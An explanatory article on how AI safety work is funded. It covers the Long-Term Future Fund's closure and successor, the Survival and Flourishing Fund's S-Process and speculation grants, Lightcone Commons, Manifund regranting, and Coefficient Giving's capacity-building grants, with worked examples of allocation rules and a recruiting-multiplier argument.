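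Michael Dickens answered that AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell. The only attempt he knew of was a set of cost-effectiveness models Sempere built in 2021. He said anyone could produce another rough estimate, but they would have to make up some of the inputs, and changing those would radically change the result. He still thought people should try it more often. Austin Chen of Manifund added that the field is small and impressions travel by word of mouth, so people have to be thick-skinned to publish criticism, and that large funders gain little by publishing analyses they can show their donors privately. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously worked at GiveWell, said that estimates in AI safety go out of date much faster than GiveWell's. One of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while a line of AI safety research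 can go in and out of fashion in a few years.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought a single ranking was hopeless because people disagree so deeply about the underlying assumptions. He suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under a particular set of assumptions. A Longview adviser also replied to Trazzi's question, saying that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, which leaves smaller donors without them.

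These are good reasons not to rank AI safety charities by extinction risk prevented per dollar, but much weaker reasons not to find out what happened to the people a fund paid. The Long-Term Future Fund was unusually well placed to study this because it scored its applications and its funding threshold changed. An applicant with an average score of 2.3 would normally have received a grant in early 2022 but been rejected in early 2023. Someone could have contacted the funded and rejected applicants three years later and counted how many in each group were working in AI safety.

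That study would have been imperfect, because the managers' scoring and the job market may have changed over time, and some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere. With a few dozen people in each group, it could have detected only a large difference. It would still have come closer to measuring counterfactual impact than anything published about the fund, and it could have been done for little money. One reader of *Review of past grants* suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on outside evaluation. At $1 million a year, that comes to $60,000 over three years, which he thought would buy four to six months of a very competent person's time.

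### Who gets the credit for Apollo Research?

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models, particularly for signs that they might deceive people. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers counted it among their successes. They also ran the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose web page *Marius Hobbhahn* describes the grant behind Apollo. Hobbhahn was a PhD student in Tübingen when he received $30,103 in July 2022 to do AI safety research for nine months alongside his doctorate. He co-founded Apollo in May 2023.

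MATS also lists Hobbhahn as an alumnus in *Marius Hobbhahn*. He was one of 58 people in its winter 2022–23 cohort, where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored him. Several others could also claim some credit for his career. His CV mentions an introductory reading group on AI safety, AI Safety Camp, a grant from Emergent Ventures, which backs ambitious individuals, and a part-time research post at Epoch that began in June 2022.

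In his assessment of Miles's videos, Sempere mentioned the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing shared credit. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join.

If only Hobbhahn, the stipend and MATS are counted, and Apollo needed all three, each gets a third of the credit. The last one added completes Apollo, and each comes last in a third of the possible orders. If Hobbhahn needed either the stipend or MATS, but not both, the stipend makes the difference in only one of the six orders, with Hobbhahn first, the stipend second and MATS last. The stipend therefore gets one-sixth of the credit, as does MATS, and Hobbhahn gets two-thirds. If he would have founded Apollo without either, he gets all of it.

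These shares always add up to all the credit for Apollo, but simple counterfactual claims may not. If Apollo needed all three, the fund and MATS can each truthfully say that it wouldn't exist without them. If Hobbhahn needed one of them but either would have been enough, neither can say this. The arithmetic doesn't show which case is the real one.

The public record slightly suggests that the stipend was helpful but not essential. Hobbhahn already had a good record of publishing safety research online, which the AI Risk Mitigation Fund gives as one reason for backing him, and he had started at Epoch the month before the award. But the stipend was so small that it could have been worthwhile even if it made little difference. If it raised the chance of Apollo existing by one percentage point, the fund paid the equivalent of about $3 million for Apollo's creation. That may well be a bargain,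 but the managers picked this example after they knew how it had turned out, and a fair price would have to include the grants that led nowhere.

### The closure

Caleb Parikh, the fund's outgoing head, announced in August 2026 that he and the other managers were stepping back and closing it. He wrote that by 2026 it was no longer one of the few funders in AI safety, because others had set up large programmes for technical research, career transitions, policy and field-building. An earlier appeal to donors, *A qualitative case for LTFF*, had expressed doubt that comprehensive replacements would appear soon and argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job.

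By 2025 the fund was barely that size, making $1.16 million in grants that year. The managers still had roughly $4 million when they closed it, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the low total, unless most of that $4 million arrived in 2026.

Parikh's comments about the managers' time fit these figures better. He and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable to them than making grants directly. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons. Parikh also doubted that the field's main problem was a lack of time to assess applications. He thought it mattered more that people notice and act on important considerations that others have underrated.

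He also said that because the fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, could create legal or reputational risk for the whole organisation. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he ended up considering only what the Centre could handle. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working that way.

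EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* presents the closure as EA Funds' own decision. The two accounts are compatible, since EA Funds could have appointed new managers and kept the name. Parikh argued against that because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgment, and he wanted a new team to earn its own reputation. But because so little was published about results, the old reputation also depended mostly on trust in those people.

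The managers kept control of most of the remaining money because donors had trusted them to spend it. They were to oversee the spending of up to three-quarters of it, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where several funders pool their grantmaking. They also forwarded almost all of the fund's applications that they had permission to share. Because Habryka had a role at both the fund and Lightcone, Lightcone waived its 5% fees. The rest of the money went to a new fund.

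### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Long-Term Future Fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026, according to the forum page *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full time, with Parikh as an adviser. At launch, Lundin was hiring an associate who would spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says that grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The fund started with about $1 million from its predecessor, enough for 23 grants of the old fund's average size or six of $150,000.

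Lundin is more interested in new organisations than the old fund was. He argues that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants to develop people, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that could employ them. He says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens. Individuals can still apply, but BlueDot is now a more obvious place to go for someone who wants six months to study machine learning.

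The full-time team is an even bigger departure from the old fund, whose head sought practitioners to manage it part-time. In August 2023 he wrote on behalf of EA Funds that hiring managers had been challenging and that he expected replacing the chair to be challenging too. He still believes that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field. But he concedes that a high volume of small grants needs dedicated staff to process applications and work closely with the operations team.

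For small grants, the case for full-time staff looks stronger. Most complaints about the old fund, such as slow answers, poorly recorded reasoning and missing follow-up, resulted from a lack of time. Practitioners may well have chosen better grantees than full-time staff would have, but nobody has measured this. A full-time grantmaker can also ask a practitioner for advice about a difficult application. EA Funds points to its Animal Welfare Fund, which raised significant money after Karolina Sarek began running it full time and hired a team. That is encouraging, but it is only one example, from a different field, and successful fundraising doesn't show that the fund chose its grants well.

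Lundin promised quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause, grant size and impact assessment, and explanations of a representative selection of grants. Grants that need to stay private will appear only in the totals. He declined to promise a response time until the team was confident it could meet it, and asked people to judge the fund by its reports. The first report is due before the end of 2026 and doesn't appear to be out yet.

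Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* doesn't extend the 2023 recommendation to the new fund, which has a different team and a slightly different remit. The researchers take it as a good sign that the outgoing managers gave Lundin about $1 million they could have distributed themselves. They expect to evaluate his fund in early 2027, once it has made enough grants to review.

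## Dividing one pool of money among many evaluators

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers averaged their scores, so one manager's low score could block an application that another rated very highly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead gives each evaluator, whom it calls a recommender, a share of the money to direct. It calls this method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because its software simulates how the grants would change if the recommenders or the funder changed their minds.

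### How the S-Process works

Each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually slopes downwards, because an organisation's first $100,000 may keep it open while its fifth $100,000 may pay for something it could do without. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much good each further dollar would do if that evaluator directed it. The software then goes through the evaluators in turn, assigning some of each one's money to the applicant they think would make the best use of the next dollar. That applicant's next dollar is then usually worth less on every evaluator's curve, so another evaluator who likes the same applicant may prefer to fund someone else.

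The first simulation is a starting point for discussion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reports that in a round in late 2023, evaluators voted on what to discuss, revised their curves and reran the simulation until the last meeting ended. The funders could then adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts three evaluators equally, so each directs $100,000. A training camp and a research lab have applied. Ana rates the camp's first $60,000 at 10 points a dollar, anything beyond that at 3, and the lab at 4. Ben and Chloe rate the camp at 0 and the lab at 6. Ana gives $60,000 to the camp and $40,000 to the lab, while Ben and Chloe give their combined $200,000 to the lab. If the funder had averaged the ratings, the camp's first $60,000 would have scored 3.3 and the lab 5.3, so the camp would have received nothing.

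The Survival and Flourishing Fund said in its 2025 announcement that its process is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, and that the resulting list doesn't represent the group's average opinion. Twelve people evaluated applications that year. Six worked on the Main Track, three on a Fairness Track for projects that would spread the power and benefits of AI more widely, and three on a Freedom Track for projects that protect liberty and self-government. The $289,000 for MATS came entirely from the Main Track evaluators, and the $200,000 for AI Safety Camp came entirely from the Freedom Track evaluators. The fund also added a simulated evaluator whose curves averaged those of the other twelve, and this evaluator allocated nothing to either programme.

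By contrast, the simulated average accounted for $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000, while the Freedom Track evaluators offered it only $10,000. FAR.AI was probably many people's third or fourth choice but few people's first.

Letting one enthusiast decide makes sense if few people can judge a given project, as Habryka said of the Long-Term Future Fund. Averaging everyone's views would let ten people who had barely looked at a project outvote the one who had studied it. But a single enthusiast who has badly misjudged a project can also get it funded. An evaluator who thinks a grant is a mistake can argue against it, give it none of their own share and publicly disown it, but it may still go ahead. At least two evaluators disowned the 2025 recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. Only one other recommendation out of nearly 90 drew any public objection.

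### Where the 2025 money went

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 and ended up recommending $34.33 million. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists each round's total beside its estimate, and most rounds since 2020 have finished above the top of the range. The budget seems to depend partly on what the evaluators find. The rounds add up to about $5 million for 2020, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024, so the budget hasn't grown steadily.

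The three Freedom Track evaluators directed $14.0 million in 2025 and the three Fairness Track evaluators directed $1.8 million, though the estimate for each track was $2–4 million. That averages $4.7 million per Freedom Track evaluator and $0.6 million per Fairness Track evaluator, compared with $2.5 million for each of the six Main Track evaluators. The announcement doesn't explain the gap, but the funder's curves determine how much each evaluator directs, so Tallinn presumably trusted the Freedom Track evaluators much more. An applicant's chances therefore depend a good deal on whom Tallinn invites and how much he trusts them.

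The announcement doesn't divide the money by cause either. The forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that $29.4 million, or 86%, went to AI. Its author looked briefly at the websites of 89 recipients and assigned each one or two causes. Counting only the organisations that clearly work mainly on AI gives $28.2 million (82%), and adding every organisation that does some AI work gives $30.6 million (89%). The author says they aren't an expert on most of the recipients, but a few mistakes wouldn't change the share much.

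Most of this money paid for research, policy and advocacy. MATS, AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS, which all train researchers, were together recommended for $1.5 million, about 4% of the total. Of that, $994,000 was only a matching pledge to PIBBSS.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million across a main round and three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It scheduled the main recommendations for September and the others for November. In its bulletin, Manifund expects a higher total of $64 million. Moskovitz's $29 million would explain the difference, since the remaining $35 million from everyone else is within the planned range.

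### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a project about to run out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes a faster route, in which about 40 "speculators" can each approve grants on their own. Their budgets average around $500,000 and total about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A speculator can approve a grant as little as a week after the application arrives, but the fund doesn't promise an answer by any date.

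The grant is an advance on whatever the next round recommends. MATS had already been awarded $95,000 this way, so a recommendation of $289,000 brought it another $194,000. If the advance is larger than the recommendation, the recipient keeps the full advance. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had $433,911 from speculators when the 2025 evaluators recommended $289,000, so it kept the larger sum.

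The fund adjusts each speculator's budget according to how evaluators rate the grants. In the fund's example, a speculator starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. The next round's evaluators value that money at $33,000, measured against the best dollar in the round. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the programme, and in this case he puts in enough to triple the value to $99,000. The speculator's new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. At that multiple, the budget grows if the evaluators think the grant was more than a third as good as the best dollar.

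This rewards speculators for agreeing with the next panel of evaluators rather than for good results. The fund calls the credits "impact futures", but it usually settles them long before anyone could know whether a newly funded researcher had done useful work. Someone good at guessing what the panel likes will therefore do as well as someone good at spotting talent. To limit one conflict of interest, the fund removes a speculator's own curves from the calculation if that person is also an evaluator.

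Speculators also decide who gets into the round. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says over 95% of past applications had one. An evaluator can add an application without one, but rarely does. So most applicants have to convince one of about 40 speculators before any of the twelve evaluators will consider them seriously.

### Thirty hours for two hundred applications

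Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, has been an evaluator for the fund four times. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a process "under a lot of strain". The fund expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, and the 2026 round had over 200 applications after the speculators had filtered them. That leaves about nine minutes for each application, including any time for meetings and writing.

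Mowshowitz always spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times that. He felt short of time in 2026, even though he knew the process well and had evaluated many of the applicants before. He partly blames procedures that make evaluators return to every application several times, to little purpose. He doesn't think anyone can keep track of 200 applications at once, even with extensive notes. But he remains positive about the fund overall. In 2026 it had better software, more money and much better projects to choose from, and he would have been happy to see his choices get far more than the round could give.

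When readers of Habryka's announcement of Lightcone Commons discussed the same problem, one who knew the fund's process well pointed out that evaluators only have to skim each application. Habryka agreed, but recalled that the fund had also assigned every application to at least one evaluator to investigate. Even skimming 200 applications for five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, more than half the official time.

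If each of the twelve evaluators spent 30 hours, that would total 360 hours, or about 1.8 hours per application. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers could spend at most an hour on each, so the S-Process isn't careless by the standards of the field. But much of that time would go to twelve people skimming the same document. Mowshowitz would rather let evaluators specialise, which Lightcone Commons allows.

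### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, first ran its own version of the process, called Lightspeed Grants, in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, about five evaluators assessed the applications, and Tallinn supplied most of the money. Individuals could apply, and so could projects with no charity behind them.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million. The individual amounts listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund include $10,600 for one person's "alignment upskilling", $52,400 for a project on women in AI safety and $282,300 for the London arm of MATS. Because many people had applied to both funders, Lightspeed's evaluators settled their amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators took those into account to avoid paying for the same thing twice.

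Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a permanent platform in July, open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators submit a ranked list instead of a curve for every applicant. An evaluator might want to fund project Alpha until further money would do as much good at Beta, then fund both until it would do as much at Gamma, and so on. Funders can rank projects the same way, rank evaluators and follow their choices, or do some of each. When several people want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

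For example, funder A is giving away $10 million and would fund a project up to $150,000. Funder B is giving away $5 million and would fund it up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. Only A wants to fund the remaining $50,000, which brings A's total to $116,667.

Lightcone adds a platform fee of 3%, and evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders give on their advice. If both funders follow an evaluator, A pays $122,500 and B pays $35,000, including fees. The project gets its full $150,000, Lightcone gets $4,500 and the evaluators get $3,000. On a round of $20 million, Lightcone would get $600,000 and the evaluators up to $400,000, less any discounts for large funders.

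If B hadn't wanted to fund the project, A would have paid the whole $150,000 and the project would have been no worse off. B's contribution therefore frees up $33,333 for A's next choice. This gives B a reason to hide its enthusiasm and let A pay. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system a little, but thinks they couldn't do it without others noticing. That seems plausible for a handful of funders who know each other, especially since each can respond to the others' changes and everyone has to approve the final result. Gaming may become harder to police if dozens of new donors join.

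Mowshowitz hopes they will. He expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and he worries that busy donors will choose safe, well-known charities, fall for grifters or put off giving for years. Habryka says a funder who brings a trusted evaluator to Lightcone can decide in two or three hours. He suggests about 10 hours for someone who needs to get to know the evaluators, and 50 for someone who wants to choose the projects without them.

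Habryka asks evaluators to do more work than funders. He tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round. They don't have to attend meetings or read every application, and Lightcone's staff give each application an initial rating of one to five stars. Mowshowitz plans to ignore most applications outside his main interests. Being selective should leave evaluators more time for the applications they do read, but it also means an unusual application might interest nobody. A commenter asked whether the staff ratings would influence how the money is divided. They probably will to some extent, because an evaluator who is short of time is likely to start with the five-star applications.

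The 2% fee pays evaluators for work that many grantmakers do for little pay, but it is an imperfect incentive. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000 whether or not the grants turn out well, and can earn more by persuading funders to give more. Funders who find out in time that an evaluator is bad can stop following them in later rounds.

Habryka also dropped the special treatment of matching pledges. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, applicants choose how much outside money they must raise for each dollar of the pledge, and the software gives them a boost for the money they would attract. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it has to raise about $2.8 million to claim its full pledge of $696,000. The boost makes sense if the pledge persuades other donors to give, but a commenter who had received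 one of these pledges said that much of the matched money would have come anyway. Lightcone's evaluators can still consider a match, but they must judge for themselves whether it would bring in new money.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. The tentative commitments came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others matched it, about $5 million from Moskovitz and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightcone was due to announce its recommendations by 23 October 2026, but doesn't appear to have published them yet. In its bulletin, Manifund expects the platform to give $45 million in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a single round of that size. Either the first round grew a lot or the figure includes money from the next one, due in January.

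One of Mowshowitz's readers asked why Lightcone should coordinate other people's giving when it often seems close to bankruptcy itself. Fees of $600,000 a round would help its finances, but they would also make it depend on the amount of money passing through its platform.

### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund gives each regrantor a separate budget, as the FTX Future Fund did earlier, and doesn't combine their judgments. Other donors can add money to the same public proposals. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, made by 22 regrantors and totalling $5.1 million. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, 14 people made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, half of them for about $6,000 or less.

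Apart Research, which helps newcomers in many countries do and publish AI safety research, appealed urgently for money because its funding would run out in June 2025. It raised $135,000, of which $115,000 came from four regrantors. Richard Ngo, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, gave $100,000, and Nuño Sempere, who had reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants, gave $50. Ngo thought that building a culture of hands-on experiments was probably the best outreach for AI safety, and that Apart had done this very well.

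Neel Nanda put $60,000 into a blogging fellowship, run by *Asterisk* magazine, that trains people to write about AI. Austin Chen added $10,000. Nanda said existing funders had overlooked the fellowship, so he wasn't worried about adverse selection. He may have been right, but a newcomer without his contacts would find it hard to tell whether other funders had overlooked a project or rejected it.

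Joel Becker made a grant more like the ones the Long-Term Future Fund used to make. He gave $32,000 to someone who wanted to spend three months moving into AI safety research and software engineering. If Tomasz, the invented physics student, had posted a similar proposal, he would have needed to persuade only one regrantor with enough money left.

Regranting can be fast because there is no round to wait for and no committee to consult. Manifund's list doesn't show how long the decisions took, but some of the grants only made sense if they were quick, such as $500 for emergency travel to a conference and an urgent $600 for someone presenting a poster in Tokyo. An evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund would see an application that small months after the conference had ended, and would have to skim it alongside 200 others.

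### Speed, effort and independence

| System | Who can say yes | Time to an answer | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund round | Evaluators and the funder | Six to eight months for a whole round | Full application |
| Speculation grant | One speculator | From one week, with no fixed limit | The same application |
| Lightcone Commons round | Evaluators or funders | Two months after the first deadline | Short application in four parts |
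| Lightcone direct grant | One person with a budget from a funder | One to two weeks is the aim | The same application |
| Manifund regrant | One regrantor | Unknown | Public proposal |

In each system, the quickest money comes from one person acting alone. Lightcone's direct grants work much like speculation grants: the next round repays the grantor for any money that the evaluators also wanted to give. Habryka expected to make few of them in the first round. An applicant who missed the August deadline by a day and got no direct grant could have waited five months, which a commenter complained was slower than other large funders. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027 and answer most people in two or three weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund took longer to answer than it promised, so applicants would be sensible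 to wait for figures on actual response times.

Lightcone asks the least of applicants. They can structure most of the application however they like and edit it after submitting, and the platform has imported recent applications made to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. Applying through Manifund is less private, because an employer can read that an applicant hopes to leave. An applicant's location can be a bigger obstacle than the application itself. Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to India or Russia, so Lightcone probably can't fund people there. An applicant in India suggested a contract for research services instead, which Indian law treats differently from a charitable gift, and Habryka said he would look into it.

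The systems offer fewer independent opinions than the number of names suggests, because some people evaluate for more than one of them. Habryka confirmed seven evaluators for Lightcone's first round, including himself. Four of them (Habryka, Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky) also appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list of speculators, and a fifth, Caleb Parikh, ran the Long-Term Future Fund. Someone whose work these people dislike can't expect an independent judgment from each funder. None of the 14 regrantors in Manifund's latest cycle is on either list, although the list of speculators is incomplete. Manifund is small, but it may therefore add more independent judgment than its budget suggests. Habryka seems to want some of that judgment too, since he named two Manifund regrantors, Ngo and Gavin Leech, among the people he hoped to recruit.

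Manifund is also the most open about who chose a grant and why. Regrantors post their reasons under their own names, and some declare conflicts of interest. One regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure mentioned that her employer was working with it on new projects. Lightcone's evaluators can share their reasoning with funders and each other, but applicants can't see it, and evaluators may use pseudonyms.

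The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish a reason for each grant, and three of its twelve evaluators in 2025 stayed anonymous. It does publish how much came from each track, which can be enough to check for favouritism. In 2025, for example, Soares was a Main Track evaluator, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he leads, received a recommendation of $1.6 million. The Main Track evaluators contributed only $46,000 of that. Almost all the rest came from the Freedom Track, where he was not an evaluator.

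## Coefficient Giving's grants for recruiting and training people

Coefficient Giving employs people to choose grants full time, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators for about 30 hours a round. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team had 11 staff in early 2026, about a third of everyone working on its AI grants. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund has ever granted. The figures come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who once chaired the Long-Term Future Fund and now works on the team.

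The team's largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Constellation (a Berkeley research centre that houses several safety organisations), LISA (a shared office in London), Tarbell (which supports journalists who cover AI) and FAR.AI's events. The team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to *AMA*, a question session with Open Philanthropy staff. The new name fits Bergal's view that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that they now more often encounter the subject directly.

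When Bergal joined in 2021, she split her time between technical research grants and capacity-building. She moved to capacity-building full time partly because she thought that team had several times more impact, perhaps ten times. She now rates technical grants much more highly, but still thinks field-building is massively underrated.

### How the staff find and approve grants

The team receives some applications through *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a request for proposals (a funder's public call for applications on a stated subject). Bergal would particularly like to fund retreats where students meet professionals, introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists, events in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-career people, and writing or videos that reach new audiences. She warns that most people who write or make videos should expect little reach, because a few successes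 get most of the attention. She thinks more people could usefully run a course or retreat, because these can do a fair amount of good without being exceptional.

One staff member leads the investigation of each grant. Since speeding up its procedures, Coefficient Giving typically requires active approval from only one other person. It recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The Long-Term Future Fund typically took about a month over far smaller grants. However, Coefficient Giving chose the Tsimerman grant to illustrate its speed, and doesn't give a median time for its own grants.

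Staff also look for projects to fund. They encourage grantees they trust to propose bigger budgets, and they consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think should exist. Many grants are renewals, and a grantmaker who has followed a programme for a year knows far more about it than they could learn from an application. Open Philanthropy first supported ARENA, which trains people in machine learning engineering for alignment work, in November 2023. It gave the programme £245,895 in July 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, and £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's page on the later grant.

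Newcomers don't have this advantage. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, describes the established funders as best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. Its founders have an interest in saying this because they want to serve the small projects and independent researchers those funders miss, but Coefficient Giving's own description of its methods suggests the same thing.

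The team also turns down well-known programmes, including AI Safety Camp, which it evaluated and which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. After someone suggested on a forum that funding the camp would be political suicide for Open Philanthropy, Eli Rose, who led the team, replied that the organisers' involvement in protests against AI companies had not been a factor in the decision.

Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main limit on its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for job applicants, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. The capacity-building team directed an average of about $14 million per person in 2025. To more than double that, staff have to make larger grants or spend less time per dollar on checking them. Coefficient Giving reports that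 it has made its grants larger and its investigations shorter. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants larger than $20 million date from 2026.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. It had already explained in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that it never receives a promising application for most of the activities its staff would like to fund. These activities include policy work in neglected countries, better security software for AI developers, and projects that improve model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

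Staff are therefore recruiting founders as well as waiting for them to come forward. In *About Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving promises talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, more direct outreach, and pitch days with partner organisations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the amounts on offer.

| Stage | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Developing an idea, building a team and testing the approach |
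| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launching and expanding an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not stated | Founding an organisation with an exceptional team, or expanding a proven one |

Founders don't need a legal entity to get pre-seed money, but they need one, or a fiscal sponsor, for seed money. They can apply for the next stage before their grant runs out, for example if their idea is working after three months. Promising candidates send a proposal and then attend a short pitch meeting, though especially strong ones may skip the proposal. Coefficient Giving wants founders to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. It will consider public-benefit corporations (companies whose legal purpose includes a social goal) but not ordinary for-profit companies.

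Coefficient Giving also advises some people not to apply. If a founder finds during the pre-seed period that an existing organisation could do the same work better, Coefficient Giving would like to hear a proposal for a new team there. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it filters out any that its systems identify as written by AI.

The smallest Tailwind grant is larger than most grants from the Transformative AI Fund, so a founder who needs $25,000 to try something for two months would do better to apply to another funder first. The results will be hard to judge whatever the size of the grant. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that they may spend years on an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure", because they will be trying to prevent something from happening.

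### The multiplier argument

Bergal's basic case for field-building is that people can multiply their impact by recruiting others. If someone takes a little time from their own research or policy work and persuades an equally able friend to do such work for the rest of their career, the recruiter almost doubles their lifetime contribution.

Count the value of the recruiter's own career in direct work as 1, and let *f* be the fraction of it they give up to recruit. The friend's career in AI safety would be worth *a*, what the friend would have done otherwise is worth *w*, and *p* is the probability that the recruiter makes the difference. The expected total is

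(1 − *f*) + *p*(*a* − *w*).

In Bergal's simple case, the friend is equally able (*a* = 1), would have contributed nothing otherwise (*w* = 0) and is certain to be persuaded (*p* = 1), so the total is 2 − *f*, just under 2.

Less generous numbers can reverse the answer. Suppose the recruiter spends two years of a 40-year career on the attempt, so *f* is 0.05. The friend would be half as productive in the field, would have done 0.2 worth of good elsewhere, and has a 10% chance of being persuaded. The total is 0.95 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.98, so the recruiter would have done more good by sticking to research. But if the recruiter spent those two years running a student group and had the same chance of persuading each of 20 such members, the total would be 0.95 + 20 × 0.03 = 1.55. Recruiting does more good than research in this example because one organiser can reach many people at once.

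Bergal applies the argument to people who would give up direct work altogether. She thinks that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, METR and Epoch, and on Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help to lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. For them *f* = 1, so with the numbers above they would each need to reach 34 students to come out ahead. But the 10% used for *p* may be far too high. Gertler guesses that BlueDot produced about 100 additional careers from 7,000 people, which would make *p* about 1.4% and raise the number of students needed to more than 230. Most of those 7,000 presumably had less contact with BlueDot than a student has with a good organiser, so the right *p* for a student group could be anywhere between 1.4% and 10%.

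Bergal admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. When she put her claim to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, he said he didn't know how many of these people had the ability to do it, but that anyone who did should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with her in general but put more emphasis on researchers who do some field-building on the side. Good research can attract people by showing them that there is useful work to do. Part-time field-building can also grow into something large, as with MATS, which full-time Stanford students started.

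When Open Philanthropy asked advisers in 2020 to estimate the value of 217 people's careers, they rated a few many times higher than most of the others. An exceptional researcher would rarely find a friend of equal ability to recruit. Someone near the hiring threshold would find one more easily, but would also be easier to replace. This supports Bergal's choice of whom to address, but it also makes the recruits less valuable, since they would be just as easy to replace. Her argument is much stronger where employers can't fill their posts than where they have plenty of good applicants.

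Some people who might make the change worry that field-building isn't a real career. A commenter on her post suggested that Coefficient Giving offer founders insurance. If a founder failed and couldn't find another decent job, it would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or $300,000 at most. The commenter expected most claimants to find work within months.

### What recruits would have done otherwise

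The nine people whose stories Bergal collected give very different answers to this. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him to treat AI safety as something to try rather than a lifelong commitment, and put him in touch with people working on it. If he is right about what he would have done otherwise, the people who influenced him helped add nearly a whole career to the field.

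Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, thought her friends in Oxford might have led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. She added that this led her to a summer fellowship, so the effect may have grown. Six months is 1/80 of a 40-year career, but it could matter much more if the most important decisions about AI are only a few years away. Her colleague Julian Hazell, who received one of the team's career grants, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but much more slowly.

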